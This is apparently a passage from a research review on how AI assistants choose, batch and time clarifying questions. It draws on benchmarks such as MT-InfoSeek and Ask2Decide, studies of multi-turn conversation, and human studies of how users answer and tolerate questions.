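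This method would find the pair of questions about the shared folders, but it can also include a useless one. Suppose the assistant could also ask an irrelevant question with a net value of −0.05. That question would rank first, because the other two are each at −0.1. All three together have a net value of 0.25, so the assistant would start with the irrelevant question.

Valuing a group of tests also takes more work as the group grows, because m yes-or-no tests have 2ᵐ possible combinations of results. For large groups, Heckerman and colleagues convert each result into a number for the strength of its evidence and add the numbers up. If the tests are independent once the true condition is known, the total approximately follows a bell curve, which the program can use to estimate the chance that the total will cross the threshold for acting. With three or four questions, an assistant can go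 through every combination instead.

Planning perfectly is much harder. With n yes-or-no questions, each one is unasked, answered yes or answered no, so there are 3ⁿ possible situations to evaluate. Ten questions give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. This takes an especially large amount of computation if a language model has to estimate the probabilities and losses for each situation. Krause and Guestrin show that choosing the best group of observations is a kind of problem that computer scientists believe is considerably harder than NP-complete ones, even when the facts are related in fairly simple ways. They also found an efficient exact method for facts that form a chain, in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. The facts about old downloads in date order might come close to forming a chain, but those in most requests won't.

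A practical compromise is to evaluate pairs of questions as well as single ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant generated five candidate questions at a time. If each had a yes-or-no answer, evaluating them singly would mean simulating ten answers, and checking all ten pairs would add forty combinations. An assistant that compares whole messages, as it should when deciding what to put in a batch, will do much of this anyway, and would find that a message asking both people about their preferred layout has a clear positive value. But the more combinations it checks, the more likely it is to find one that looks worthwhile only because its estimates are wrong. It should therefore send a message made up of questions that would each be worthless alone only if the estimated benefit clearly exceeds the burden of asking.

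## Does spreading questions over several turns bring better information?

The calculations so far describe an assistant that knows which facts it lacks and how they are related. A real model has to work out what to ask, and if it chooses badly, reading each answer before choosing the next question may help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*

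### Measuring what a model finds out

Their test, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The researchers made all the problems, except a general-knowledge game of twenty questions, by removing facts from complete ones, so they know which facts a model has to ask for. They define k as the smallest number of missing facts that settles the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. In their example, an animal that can swim is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always identifies it. No two facts would always do so, so k is 3. A conversation may still be shorter, because an animal with gills must be the shark.

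The logic problems give rules about a person called Alice, for example that she is smart if she is plain and proud, along with a few facts about her. The model has to work out whether some other statement is true. The biology problems describe small networks of genes that switch each other on and off. The model gets the rules and the starting state of some genes, and has to predict how the network will settle. A program answered the model's questions, and in the main tests it gave valid answers that revealed as little as possible, so that a model could not succeed through unusually helpful replies.

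Huang and colleagues recorded whether each model answered correctly and whether it had gathered enough facts to determine the answer. They call the second measure *final sufficiency*. The two rates can differ widely because models guess. With three facts missing from a logic problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gathered enough facts 40.5 per cent of the time but answered correctly 67.5 per cent of the time. These problems have only two possible answers, so guessing at random whenever it lacked enough facts would have given the model a score of about 70 per cent.

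A model can also get the facts it needs and still give the wrong answer. On the simpler of two sets of arithmetic problems, when four numbers were missing, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B obtained enough numbers in 60 per cent of cases but gave the right answer in only 32 per cent.

### The same number of questions, grouped differently

Huang and colleagues told each model how many turns it had and how many questions it could ask per turn. For example, a model might get four questions in a single turn, or one question in each of four turns. In the logic and gene problems, models often had higher final sufficiency when they spread the same number of questions over more turns. On their project page, the researchers make the stronger claim that spreading questions "usually beats asking them all at once".

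To check whether the grudging answers explained the result, they also reran the gene problems with four models and two other answering programs, one that chose valid answers at random and one that chose the most helpful ones. Final sufficiency rose with the turn budget in 54 of 64 fitted trends. Most of the exceptions came from problems about the final state of a single gene. The direction of the effect was therefore fairly consistent, but this count doesn't measure the size of the gains.

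No logic problem was missing more than three facts, so four well-chosen questions in one turn would always have been enough. Extra turns must therefore help largely because models have difficulty choosing all their questions in advance.

The arithmetic problems gave the opposite result. Models did worse when they could ask for only one number per turn than when they could ask for everything at once, because they often stopped too early and guessed. In the harder set, with four numbers missing, the open model Qwen3-30B asked an average of 1.09 questions and obtained enough numbers in 26 per cent of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B asked an average of 1.76 and did so in 42 per cent.

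Stronger models largely avoided the problem. GPT-5-mini asked exactly four questions every time and always had enough numbers. Its accuracy was about the same whether it asked for the numbers together or separately, and Gemini 3 Flash's changed only slightly.

One likely reason for the difference between subjects is that waiting for one answer before asking the next question helps little in arithmetic. If a total depends on two missing numbers, the model needs both, whatever the first turns out to be. In a logic problem, learning that Alice is not proud can rule out one route to the conclusion and make a different fact worth asking about.

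The wording of the instructions may also explain some of the early stopping in arithmetic. In the logic and gene problems, the researchers warned models that they didn't have enough facts and must ask before answering. The arithmetic instructions had no such warning and told models to use fewer turns when possible. When the researchers removed the warning from the gene problems, final sufficiency fell by 5 to 14 percentage points for three weaker models but did not measurably change for GPT-5-mini.

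Weaker models also improved when the researchers prevented them from stopping early. In logic problems with three missing facts, the researchers rejected any answer a model gave before asking its third question. Qwen3-30B's final sufficiency rose from 27.5 to 53.2 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's from 56.0 to 65.7 per cent. The changes for GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B were small enough that they could be due to chance. A developer could not copy this rule directly, because it depends on knowing how many facts are missing.

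### Why batches miss facts

To write a good batch of questions, a model has to identify how many facts are missing and which ones. Huang and colleagues tested both abilities on the logic problems, without any conversation.

Models treated an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6 per cent of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, even though the available answers left equal room for both mistakes. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5 per cent of problems with one missing fact, 50 per cent with two and 25.5 per cent with three. A model that underestimates the number before sending its only batch of questions will ask too few. If it asks one at a time, it can still notice after the second answer that it needs a third.

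Identifying the missing facts was harder still. Models could choose up to four, but none named exactly the right set in more than 40 per cent of problems with two missing facts, or 20 per cent of those with three. Telling them how many facts to choose helped only modestly.

Scoring a batch by whether it names the exact set of needed facts is harsh, because a list with both needed facts and one harmless extra counts as wrong. The share of needed facts that appear anywhere in the list is a fairer measure. For logic problems with two missing facts, the table compares this share with final sufficiency when the same models asked one question at a time.

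| Model | Needed facts included in one list | Problems with enough facts after asking one at a time | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5% | 97.5% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.8% | 90.8% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | 60.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.2% | 49.0% | 3.5 |

GPT-5's lists covered the highest share of needed facts of any model tested, but still left out nearly half. The comparison gives an advantage to asking one question at a time, because models then had up to ten turns, while a list could contain only four facts. But extra questions cannot fully explain the difference, because Gemini 3 Flash averaged only 2.3 questions and still gathered everything it needed in 60 per cent of problems.

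How well a model asked questions also depended a lot on the subject. When a logic problem was missing three facts, GPT-5 gathered enough information in 95.5 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 per cent. When the task was to predict the final state of a whole gene network with four facts missing, GPT-5 gathered enough in 62.8 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.6 per cent. A developer who tested batches of questions on one kind of request would have little reason to assume the same result on another.

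### Poor first questions and the wrong order

A model that asks one question at a time can recover from a poor first question. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which the first did not but the second did. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, final sufficiency differed between the two groups by at most five percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by at most ten for the other two.

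The second group leaves out conversations in which the model missed twice, so the comparison shows that a poor first question does little damage if the next one is good, but not how often models correct themselves. A model that has to ask all its questions in one message has no chance to correct itself.

Persistence seemed to matter more when more facts were missing. With one fact missing, models that asked better questions in the first three turns also had higher final sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.60 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With three missing, that correlation disappeared, while the correlation between the number of turns and final sufficiency rose from 0.19 to 0.66. These figures compare different models, so they may partly reflect better models being more persistent.

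For the medical problems, the researchers used 59 diagnostic procedures in which one finding determines what to check next. For example, a patient with chronic pelvic pain needs a different examination from one with acute pain. This branching already favours waiting for each answer before asking the next question. The researchers examined whether models asked questions in the order the procedure requires, but they did not compare batches with single questions on these problems.

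In 121 conversations about problems with three missing facts, GPT-5-mini obtained all the needed facts. It chose the right recommendation in 82 per cent of those where it asked in the proper order, and in 62 per cent of the others. Missing information cannot explain this gap. Either the model used the facts less well when they arrived out of order, or it understood some cases poorly and therefore both asked in the wrong order and chose the wrong recommendation.

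When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the written procedures, the figures rose to 98 per cent for conversations in the proper order and 93 per cent for the others. That fits the second explanation, although only 15 conversations were out of order.

### When a task arrives in pieces

Spreading information over several turns can also make a model's work worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. One mathematics problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages explained that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

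The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces, one at a time, than when it received the original instruction. When all the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, scores averaged 95 per cent of those for the original instruction. Splitting and rewording the instructions therefore accounted for little of the loss.

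Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16 per cent on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, and assumed the rest. When more information arrived, they kept relying on the faulty attempt. In the snowball problem, a model might ignore melting, answer three hours, and then try to adjust that answer instead of starting again. The right answer is five hours, because after melting Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

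Their models date from 2025 or earlier, but later work points to related weaknesses. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that ten models tended to answer too early and performed substantially worse as conversations grew longer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in tests of multi-turn question answering, a Qwen model scored 93 to 94 per cent for choosing the right action during the conversation but gave a correct final answer only 34 to 35 per cent of the time.

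### How far the results conflict

The two main studies measure different things. Huang and colleagues left the model to find the missing facts and counted how often it found enough (final sufficiency). Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user eventually supply every fact and measured the quality of the model's work. If a model gathered more information by asking one question at a time but then used it poorly, final sufficiency would reflect only the gain in information.

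The conversations also had different rules. In the logic problems, a model could reply only with a question or a final answer, and answering ended the conversation, so it never had a faulty draft of its own to build on. Laban and Hayashi let models reply in any form, didn't tell them that information was missing, and had the user reveal more whether or not the model asked. Their results are therefore most worrying for an assistant that starts work early and revises as it goes. Anthropic's instruction that Claude try answering an ambiguous query before asking for clarification carries some of this risk, especially on long tasks where one assumption affects everything that follows.

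Laban and Hayashi's results also don't show that an assistant should ask its questions in a batch, because a batch still splits the task between the user's unclear request and the later message containing the answers. In a smaller experiment, they divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models were much less reliable with two pieces than with the whole instruction in one message from the start, and dividing the instructions further made little difference.

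An assistant that has to ask questions can still put together the whole instruction before it starts work. Laban and Hayashi tried something similar by having the user repeat every piece of the instruction in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces arrived separately, 76.6 with the final summary and 93.0 with the original instruction, so the summary recovered about half the loss.

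The earlier attempts were still in the conversation and may have kept misleading the model. In a new conversation containing only the bulleted list, GPT-4o scored 90.9. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation. A developer could have the assistant do this itself: ask over as many turns as it needs, write out the complete request, and then work from that text alone. The written request would have to be accurate, because a mistake in it would affect everything that followed.

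### When an extra turn is worth having

Two of the earlier comparisons between batches and single questions fit the difference between logic and arithmetic. A single batch did slightly better in Yuan and colleagues' design test, where missing dimensions are like missing numbers in a sum. Asking one at a time took fewer questions in Bıyık and Sadigh's robotics experiments, where each answer helped the program choose a more useful next question. Both used simulated users, but they suggest that a model should wait for an answer before asking more when that answer is likely to change its next question.

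MT-InfoSeek doesn't settle whether the benefit justifies the user's time, because Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome and don't penalize waiting for a reply. With the earlier figures for turns and questions, asking four questions in four turns adds 2.4 more to the user's burden than asking them in one message. If spreading the questions raises the chance of getting all the necessary facts by 20 percentage points, it is worthwhile only if having those facts is worth more than 12 on the same scale. If it raises the chance by only 10 points, they must be worth more than 24.

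A compromise with a smaller penalty would be to send two messages of two questions each. The total penalty would be 2.4, only 0.8 more than for a single batch, and the model could still choose half its questions after seeing some answers. If this raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the gain would outweigh the added penalty when the facts were worth more than 8.

Simulated users also answered the questions in MT-InfoSeek. A language model answered them in the medical problems and twenty questions, and programs answered the rest. They never tire or skip a question, and they volunteer less than people do. In the logic problems, for example, the program reveals only what the model being tested asks about.

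In the desktop example, a model that relies on a single message may miss a relevant fact, such as that a second person also keeps files there. It can ask about deletion and layout together and use a second turn only if the reply reveals something else it needs to ask.

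## What people do when asked several questions

When an assistant asks about deletion and layout in one message, the user may answer one question and forget the other, send a short reply that could answer either, or give up. Some of the evidence comes from experiments with AI assistants, and the rest comes from recordings of people questioning each other. The recordings need more careful interpretation because a witness in court is less free to ignore a question than someone using a chat app.

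### Several questions in one breath

Linell, Hofvendahl and Lindholm (2003), in *Multi-unit questions in institutional interactions*, studied about 18 hours of recordings in Swedish, including trials, police interrogations, welfare interviews, maternity appointments and medical consultations. In about 16 per cent of the turns in which somebody asked a question, the speaker added another question or a statement before the other person gave a proper reply. They examined nearly 400 of these longer turns, and about half contained only questions.

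In the recordings from courts, police stations, welfare offices and maternity clinics, 81 per cent of the added questions narrowed or reworded the question before. One police officer asked what jobs a suspect had had, then immediately asked whether the suspect had been with the same employer all along. The suspect's "yes" answered both questions, but after a "no" the officer would still have had to ask about the other jobs.

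An assistant does something similar when it writes, "How should I arrange the files? By date?" The second question adds little work for the user because it suggests an answer to the first. It can also steer the user towards that answer, which matters much more when the assistant is asking for permission to delete files than when it is asking how to arrange them.

When the questions really are different, people usually deal with the last one first, a rule that Linell and colleagues take from the sociologist Harvey Sacks. In an exception they found, a prosecutor asked a witness whereabouts he had been, where he had been standing and what he had seen. The witness answered all three questions in order, probably because they followed the order of his story. A voice assistant might therefore put the question about deletion last, or ask its questions in an order that the user would naturally follow.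 In a written message the user can look back at the earlier questions, so the order may matter less.

People were also more likely to respond to a question than to a statement near it, even when the statement came last. This could cause trouble for an assistant that mixes questions with stated assumptions. If it writes, "I'll delete the old downloads. Do you want the rest by date or by project?", many users will reply only about the layout, and their silence about the downloads is poor evidence that they agree.

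Speakers often ended by leaving room for an answer they had not suggested. A doctor asked a patient whether she drank alcohol, "much or a little", then added "or not at all or how would you say". She replied that she drank very little or not at all. In related research, Lindholm found that patients did not treat such endings as separate questions. The text box in Anthropic's coding forms similarly lets users give an answer the form didn't suggest, and probably adds very little effort.

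A clear introduction can make later questions shorter. One midwife told an expectant mother that she was asking about different illnesses, then named them one at a time: cardiovascular disease, mental illness, gynaecological disease, blood clots. The mother answered "no" to each. Face to face, a turn like this takes a second or two, so combining the questions would save little time. Combining them saves more when an agent's user has left the room, because each separate question could mean another wait for the user to return.

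These recordings show how people build and handle such questions. But Linell and colleagues did not count how often a question went unanswered, and they left most of the analysis of replies to other studies.

### Two questions with one answer

Survey designers warn against *double-barrelled* questions, which join two questions but allow only one answer, such as "Shall I delete the strays and sort the rest by date?" A user who says "no" may object to the deletion, the sorting or both. Huffman's algorithm selected this question for the desktop, where it works because the assistant takes "no" to rule out only that combination. The assistant would be wrong to take it as an objection to both parts.

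A "yes" can be more dangerous, because somebody who was thinking about the layout may agree without having considered the deletion, and the assistant can't tell whether they considered it.

A batch keeps the answers separate. If the assistant asks, "May I delete the strays? And should I sort the rest by date or by project?" and the user replies "by date", the question about deletion is clearly still open. The assistant can ask again or archive the strays instead. The number of question marks doesn't reliably show whether answers will stay separate. The earlier question about a child's age and weight has only one question mark, but nobody could confuse the two answers.

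A carelessly worded batch can have the same problem as a double-barrelled question. If the assistant asks, "May I delete the strays? Shall I empty the bin too?" and the user types "yes", the answer could apply to either question or both. Separate boxes or buttons for each question avoid this. In plain text, the assistant can number its questions or include only one yes-or-no question. It should not treat an unclear "yes" as permission to delete anything, because on the earlier numbers it needs to be about 98 per cent sure.

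### Whether people mind being asked

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) describes an early experiment in which an AI assistant asked several questions at once. Participants recruited through social media advertisements asked for a short document, such as a letter or a memo. The system showed them three questions together, each with its own box, and prompted them to answer all three. It then produced one document using their answers and another using only the original request, and showed the two side by side in random order.

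In 71 comparisons, people preferred the document based on their answers 41 times, preferred the other one 25 times, and had no preference five times. In 36 cases, they then improved one or both documents with further instructions. After that, they preferred the version based on their answers by 18 to 13, a difference that could be chance. Correcting a first draft may therefore achieve much of what the questions did, but 36 cases are too few to show that the two approaches are equally good.

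The comparison was also flawed because the two versions had different instructions. When the model wrote the document based on answers, it was told to provide "creative original insights" and a high-quality result that met the user's needs. For the other version, the only comparable instruction was a general one to be helpful and professional. Some of the preference may have come from the better instructions.

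In a survey at the end, 59 per cent of participants disagreed that answering the questions was annoying, and 74 per cent said the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. The survey also found that 84 per cent were willing to answer questions if this led to better results, but that condition makes the figure weaker evidence. In an earlier pilot, people had seen little value in questions about their name or organisation, which they could easily fill in afterwards. How burdensome a question feels evidently depends on whether the user can see the point of it.

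People requested 89 documents and abandoned 14 of them (16 per cent) before finishing the study. Tix does not report at what point they left, so the share abandoned because of the questions could be much lower.

Some users want to be asked more questions. *CLARITY* (2025) reports that in a late 2024 pilot on a telehealth service, 31 per cent of users said the assistant had asked too few. Patients expect questions about their symptoms and have an obvious reason to answer carefully. The same number of questions might irritate someone who wanted help writing a quick email.

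Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Adobe report a different experience with business customers in *ECLAIR*. Some users typed only keywords into the company's assistant, as they would into a search engine, and guessing what they wanted often served them better than asking. The team observed this while developing the product but did not measure it.

The team nevertheless designed its system to avoid unnecessary questions. On 100 difficult requests from real users, human annotators agreed with 90 per cent of its decisions to ask, compared with 73 per cent for an older method. But it caught only 64 per cent of the requests that needed a question, while the older method caught 83 per cent. That trade-off makes sense if a missed question leads to a slightly wrong search result, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that deletes files.

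Adobe also tried to make each question easier to answer. When a name could refer to two things, the assistant showed a button for each. In some other cases it answered first and mentioned the other possible meaning at the end, so only users who meant something else needed to reply.

### When people stop answering

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested how many questions people will answer if they can stop at any time. Each of the 76 paid participants looked at a photograph and described it to an assistant, which had to write a description that an image generator could use to recreate the picture. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time. The researchers offered participants a bonus for good results.

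People gave a median of three answers per round across 456 rounds, and between one and five in the middle half of rounds. Participants could see the photograph throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted. A user who is still deciding might find each question harder to answer, though one with more at stake might be more patient.

Each participant used both the original assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, and a version the researchers had trained. In training, they removed details from descriptions of images and rewarded the model when it recovered them by questioning a simulated user. People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained version and 4.90 from the original. The results were also closer to the photograph with the trained version, though the gain was modest. On a measure where identical images score 1, the conversation improved similarity by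 0.016 with the trained version and 0.0085 with the original.

Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people continue while they still have something important to tell the assistant, and stop once they feel they have said enough. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the trained version's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, which made each exchange more work.

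Either explanation would make simulated users with a fixed amount of patience unrealistic. The researchers had trained a model with simulated users who became more likely to quit with each question. When tested with such users, it recovered 66 per cent of the missing details, compared with 69 per cent for a model trained with users who never quit. Neither kind of simulated user considered how useful the conversation had been when deciding whether to continue, though the people in the experiment may have.

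A developer therefore can't assume that three is the number of questions people will tolerate. The same participants answered almost five questions from one assistant and fewer than three from another, and they got better results from the one that asked fewer.

### Less checking afterwards

Answering questions can also change how people treat the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

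Only 17 per cent of those who answered questions agreed that answering had been extra work, and 91 per cent found the questions relevant. They were more satisfied with the assistant and felt that it understood them better. They also asked for fewer changes based on personal taste, in 11 per cent of cases instead of 19 per cent, so the questions saved some later corrections.

But they spent less time reading the recommendation, averaging 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent for people who had answered no questions. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76 per cent compared with 61, so the questions had made people more likely to accept recommendations in general.

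The effect was strongest on subjects the assistant had asked about. In one task, a user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. It then recommended a lock that fitted their preference but would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with this kind of mistake, compared with 43 per cent of those with a mistake on a subject the assistant had not asked about.

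Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the conversation made people less careful or whether they relaxed because the recommendation matched their choices. Real assistants usually both converse with people and make recommendations that match their choices, so the practical risk is similar either way. The participants also had no real money at stake, and might have read more carefully if they had been buying the lock.

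The cost model left this effect out. Suppose one desktop clean-up in a hundred contains a mistake that would cause a loss of 100 and that the user could catch by checking the plan. If answering questions makes users 13 percentage points more likely to miss the mistake, the added expected loss is 0.01 × 0.13 × 100 = 0.13. That is more than half of the 0.2 counted earlier for reading and answering a question.

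The assistant should check the parts of its plan that it has asked about, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. A user who has just agreed to delete the strays may not read a list of 43 files closely, so the assistant should look through the list and point out contract-scan.pdf.

Poor clarifying questions may take effort to answer without helping. Zheng and colleagues cite research on search engines in which good clarifying questions helped people search and poor ones hindered them. They also cite a study in which clarifying questions increased people's trust and confidence in a conversational system but could demand more mental effort.

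### The burden of a turn and the burden of a question

None of these experiments compared people who got a set of questions together with people who got the same questions one at a time, so we cannot use them to estimate r, the fixed burden of a turn, separately from p, the burden of each question.

In the image experiment, conversations with the trained assistant averaged about 2.1 fewer exchanges but 72 more words, counting both questions and answers. As a rough estimate, if every word takes equal effort, the trained assistant saved people effort as long as each exchange, apart from its words, took more effort than reading or writing about 35 words. That seems plausible but not certain for someone sitting at the screen, and very likely for someone who has to stop other work and remember what the assistant was doing.

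People also finished sooner with the trained assistant, averaging 440 seconds per round instead of 534. Part of that difference may come from shorter waits for replies, because the trained model generated less than half as much text, with most of the reduction in reasoning that users never saw. The difference also doesn't show how annoying people found each turn.

The figures are even less certain outside chat. None of these experiments tested voice assistants, whose users must remember the rest of a batch while answering the first question, or coding agents that work while the user does something else. With a coding agent, the main burden may be the interruption, or an hour's delay because nobody saw the agent's question.

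The experiments also don't show how often people skip the important question in a batch, because Tix prompted people to answer every question and Pranav M R and colleagues had the assistant ask only one at a time. The true rate could therefore be above or below one user in six, the break-even figure on the desktop.

A company that runs an assistant could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning users to receive the same two questions either together or separately. It would need to record unanswered questions and mistakes in the finished work as well as the time taken, because a quick reply is little use if it doesn't say whether the assistant may delete anything. Until someone runs that test, an assistant that asks about both layout and deletion but gets an answer only about layout should archive the stray items rather than delete them.

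## Can current models find the question that matters and tell when to stop?

An assistant has to ask about the right facts, whether it asks one question at a time or several at once. MT-InfoSeek measured whether models gathered enough facts to settle a problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study still in progress, tests whether models ask about facts that would change their plan or about facts that only sound important.

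### A test with misleading facts

Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing delivery vehicles and rostering nurses. The model gets a short request and some incomplete or outdated records. An *operator*, playing the member of staff who wants the plan, knows several facts that the records lack. The model can question the operator, use a solver (a program that finds the best plan under given rules) and then submit a plan. The researchers warn the model that its first plan is the one that counts, so it should ask before planning. If the operator rejects that plan, the model has two chances to revise it.

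An impossible plan, such as one that gets a driver back too late, has a loss of 1. A workable plan is scored by how much worse it is than the best one, as a proportion, and its loss can never exceed 1. The researchers also used a solver to calculate each missing fact's minimax regret, which is the worst-case loss of the safest plan when the model doesn't know whether that fact is true. If the regret is 0, the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so asking can't improve it.

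In one task, the model plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles while trying to keep the total distance short. Vehicle 1 must return by 11:40 according to the records, but today its deadline is 10:00. Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, although both sound equally important, because vehicle 2 already returns in time under at least one best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second deadline a *twin*, a fact of the same form that makes no difference. The benchmark has 131 facts that change the plan and 95 twins.

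A fact can affect the result without affecting the plan. In a task about blending sweets, the records contain an old price for glucose syrup. The best possible profit appears to be $3,250 at the old price but is $2,800 at the true one. The best blend is the same at both prices, so a model loses nothing by not asking about the syrup. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and a model that plans without it has a regret of 0.093.

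### A question's value depends on the other answers

Tang and colleagues calculated each regret twice, once for a model given only the records and once for a model already given every other missing fact. The two figures can be very different.

| Missing fact in the ride task | Regret knowing only the records | Regret knowing all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
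| No passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (the twin) | 0 | 0 |

The first two facts only rule out routes, so the regret here is the extra distance they add to the best plan. If the records were right about everything else, the earlier deadline would make the best plan 35.3 per cent longer. Once the other facts are taken into account, the deadline adds only 0.7 per cent, presumably because they have already shifted the plan towards routes that bring vehicle 1 back early.

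By contrast, keeping to the limit on riding time adds 14.1 per cent to the distance after the other facts have changed the routes. With the records alone, the limit seems irrelevant because a best plan already keeps every ride under 25 minutes.

A model that ranked all its questions at the start would put the deadline first and leave out the limit on riding time, because it would judge each question on its own. This task is much more like real work than two people sharing a desktop. The model can reduce the problem by recalculating the value of every question after each reply, including questions it has already dismissed.

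### What four models asked

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator based on how real people replied. In the table, an unworkable plan is one that nobody could carry out under the true conditions.

| Model | Questions per task | Plan-changing facts learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Last plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
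| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

When the researchers supplied all the missing facts in advance, the models produced unworkable plans on only 5 to 28 per cent of tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them, so it could do the planning but did not get the facts it needed.

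The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 per cent of the plan-changing facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. Those figures include some facts that the operator volunteered. Counting only the facts the models asked about, the ranges are 36 to 39 per cent and 27 to 31 per cent. Each model attempted each task only once, so a gap of five or ten points for a single model could be chance, although all three models learned a larger share of the plan-changing facts than of the twins.

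Task size made a large difference. On 17 of the bigger tasks, which involve many named flights, ships or clients, all three models learned slightly more of the twins than of the plan-changing facts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the averages imply that on the other 26 tasks it learned about 62 per cent of the plan-changing facts and 42 per cent of the twins. It therefore seems somewhat able to tell the two apart when there are few things to ask about, but not when there are many.

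Asking more questions did not make up for this. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on those 17 tasks, more than on any of the smaller tasks, but still found only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

The models were also poor at telling when to stop. The operator could send up to 15 messages and the score included no penalty for asking, but Gemini 3.8 Flash asked fewer than four questions on average. On the two largest tasks it asked none, while GPT-6.1 Sol asked 15. The models had nothing to gain by stopping early here, though an assistant that has to weigh the user's time against the benefit of an answer might reasonably do so.

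A better approach would be to draft a plan and ask about the assumptions it depends on. If the draft has vehicle 1 returning at 11:30, an earlier deadline would make the plan fail, so the model should check that deadline. If vehicle 2 returns at 9:45, its deadline probably doesn't matter. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions by regret, but they have not yet tested a model that does so.

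### The question the rules do not allow

Ask2Decide is harder than an ordinary conversation in that the simulated operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as a particular vehicle or client. If the model asks "any other constraints?", it learns nothing. If a question covers more than three objects, the operator asks the model to be more specific.

The researchers made this rule because a broad question could otherwise bring out every missing fact at once, but that is a good reason for a real assistant to ask one. A dispatcher asked "Has anything changed since these records were made?" would probably mention the driver who has to be back by 10:00. The figure of 58 to 98 per cent for unworkable plans therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often these models would fail with a cooperative member of staff.

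The comparison between plan-changing facts and twins is more convincing because the rule applies equally to both. Specific questions are also necessary when a broad one isn't enough, as with the user who has forgotten about the scanned contract.

### People give less help after a mistake

To see how real people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the smaller tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked the questions. The participants weren't experts in transport or staffing, so the researchers gave them notes with the missing facts, a check on whether each plan would work, and optional hints about which note each question was about.

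When people replied to a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A person might say only that the plan wouldn't work. An ordinary language model playing the operator left out the fact in 7 per cent of such replies. People's replies were about a third shorter than the model's.

Many of the earlier experiments used simulated users, and this result suggests that some of them made corrections look too easy. If an assistant acts first and waits for objections, the user may say only "no, that's wrong", and the assistant will need another turn to find out why. That would raise k, the burden of correcting a mistake, in the earlier calculation for a first attempt.

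The short replies did surprisingly little damage to the finished plans. After revisions, 7.6 per cent of plans were unworkable with human operators, compared with 6.1 per cent with the ordinary simulated one. But the tasks were small, and a model can infer from even an uninformative rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet revising after rejections lowered its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Revisions would come too late on the desktop, where the user would object only after the files were gone.

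### Estimating value with a language model

Nobody has a solver for most everyday requests. Dong and colleagues instead had a language model estimate the value of each question. Before every turn, their program goes through these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible state of what the user wants, based on the conversation so far.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
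3. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. Combining these predictions with the probabilities gives the chance of each reply.
4. The program adds each imagined reply to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program calculates the question's value from these estimates and subtracts the penalty for asking.

The results tell the assistant which question to ask or whether to act, so a developer doesn't have to set a confidence threshold.

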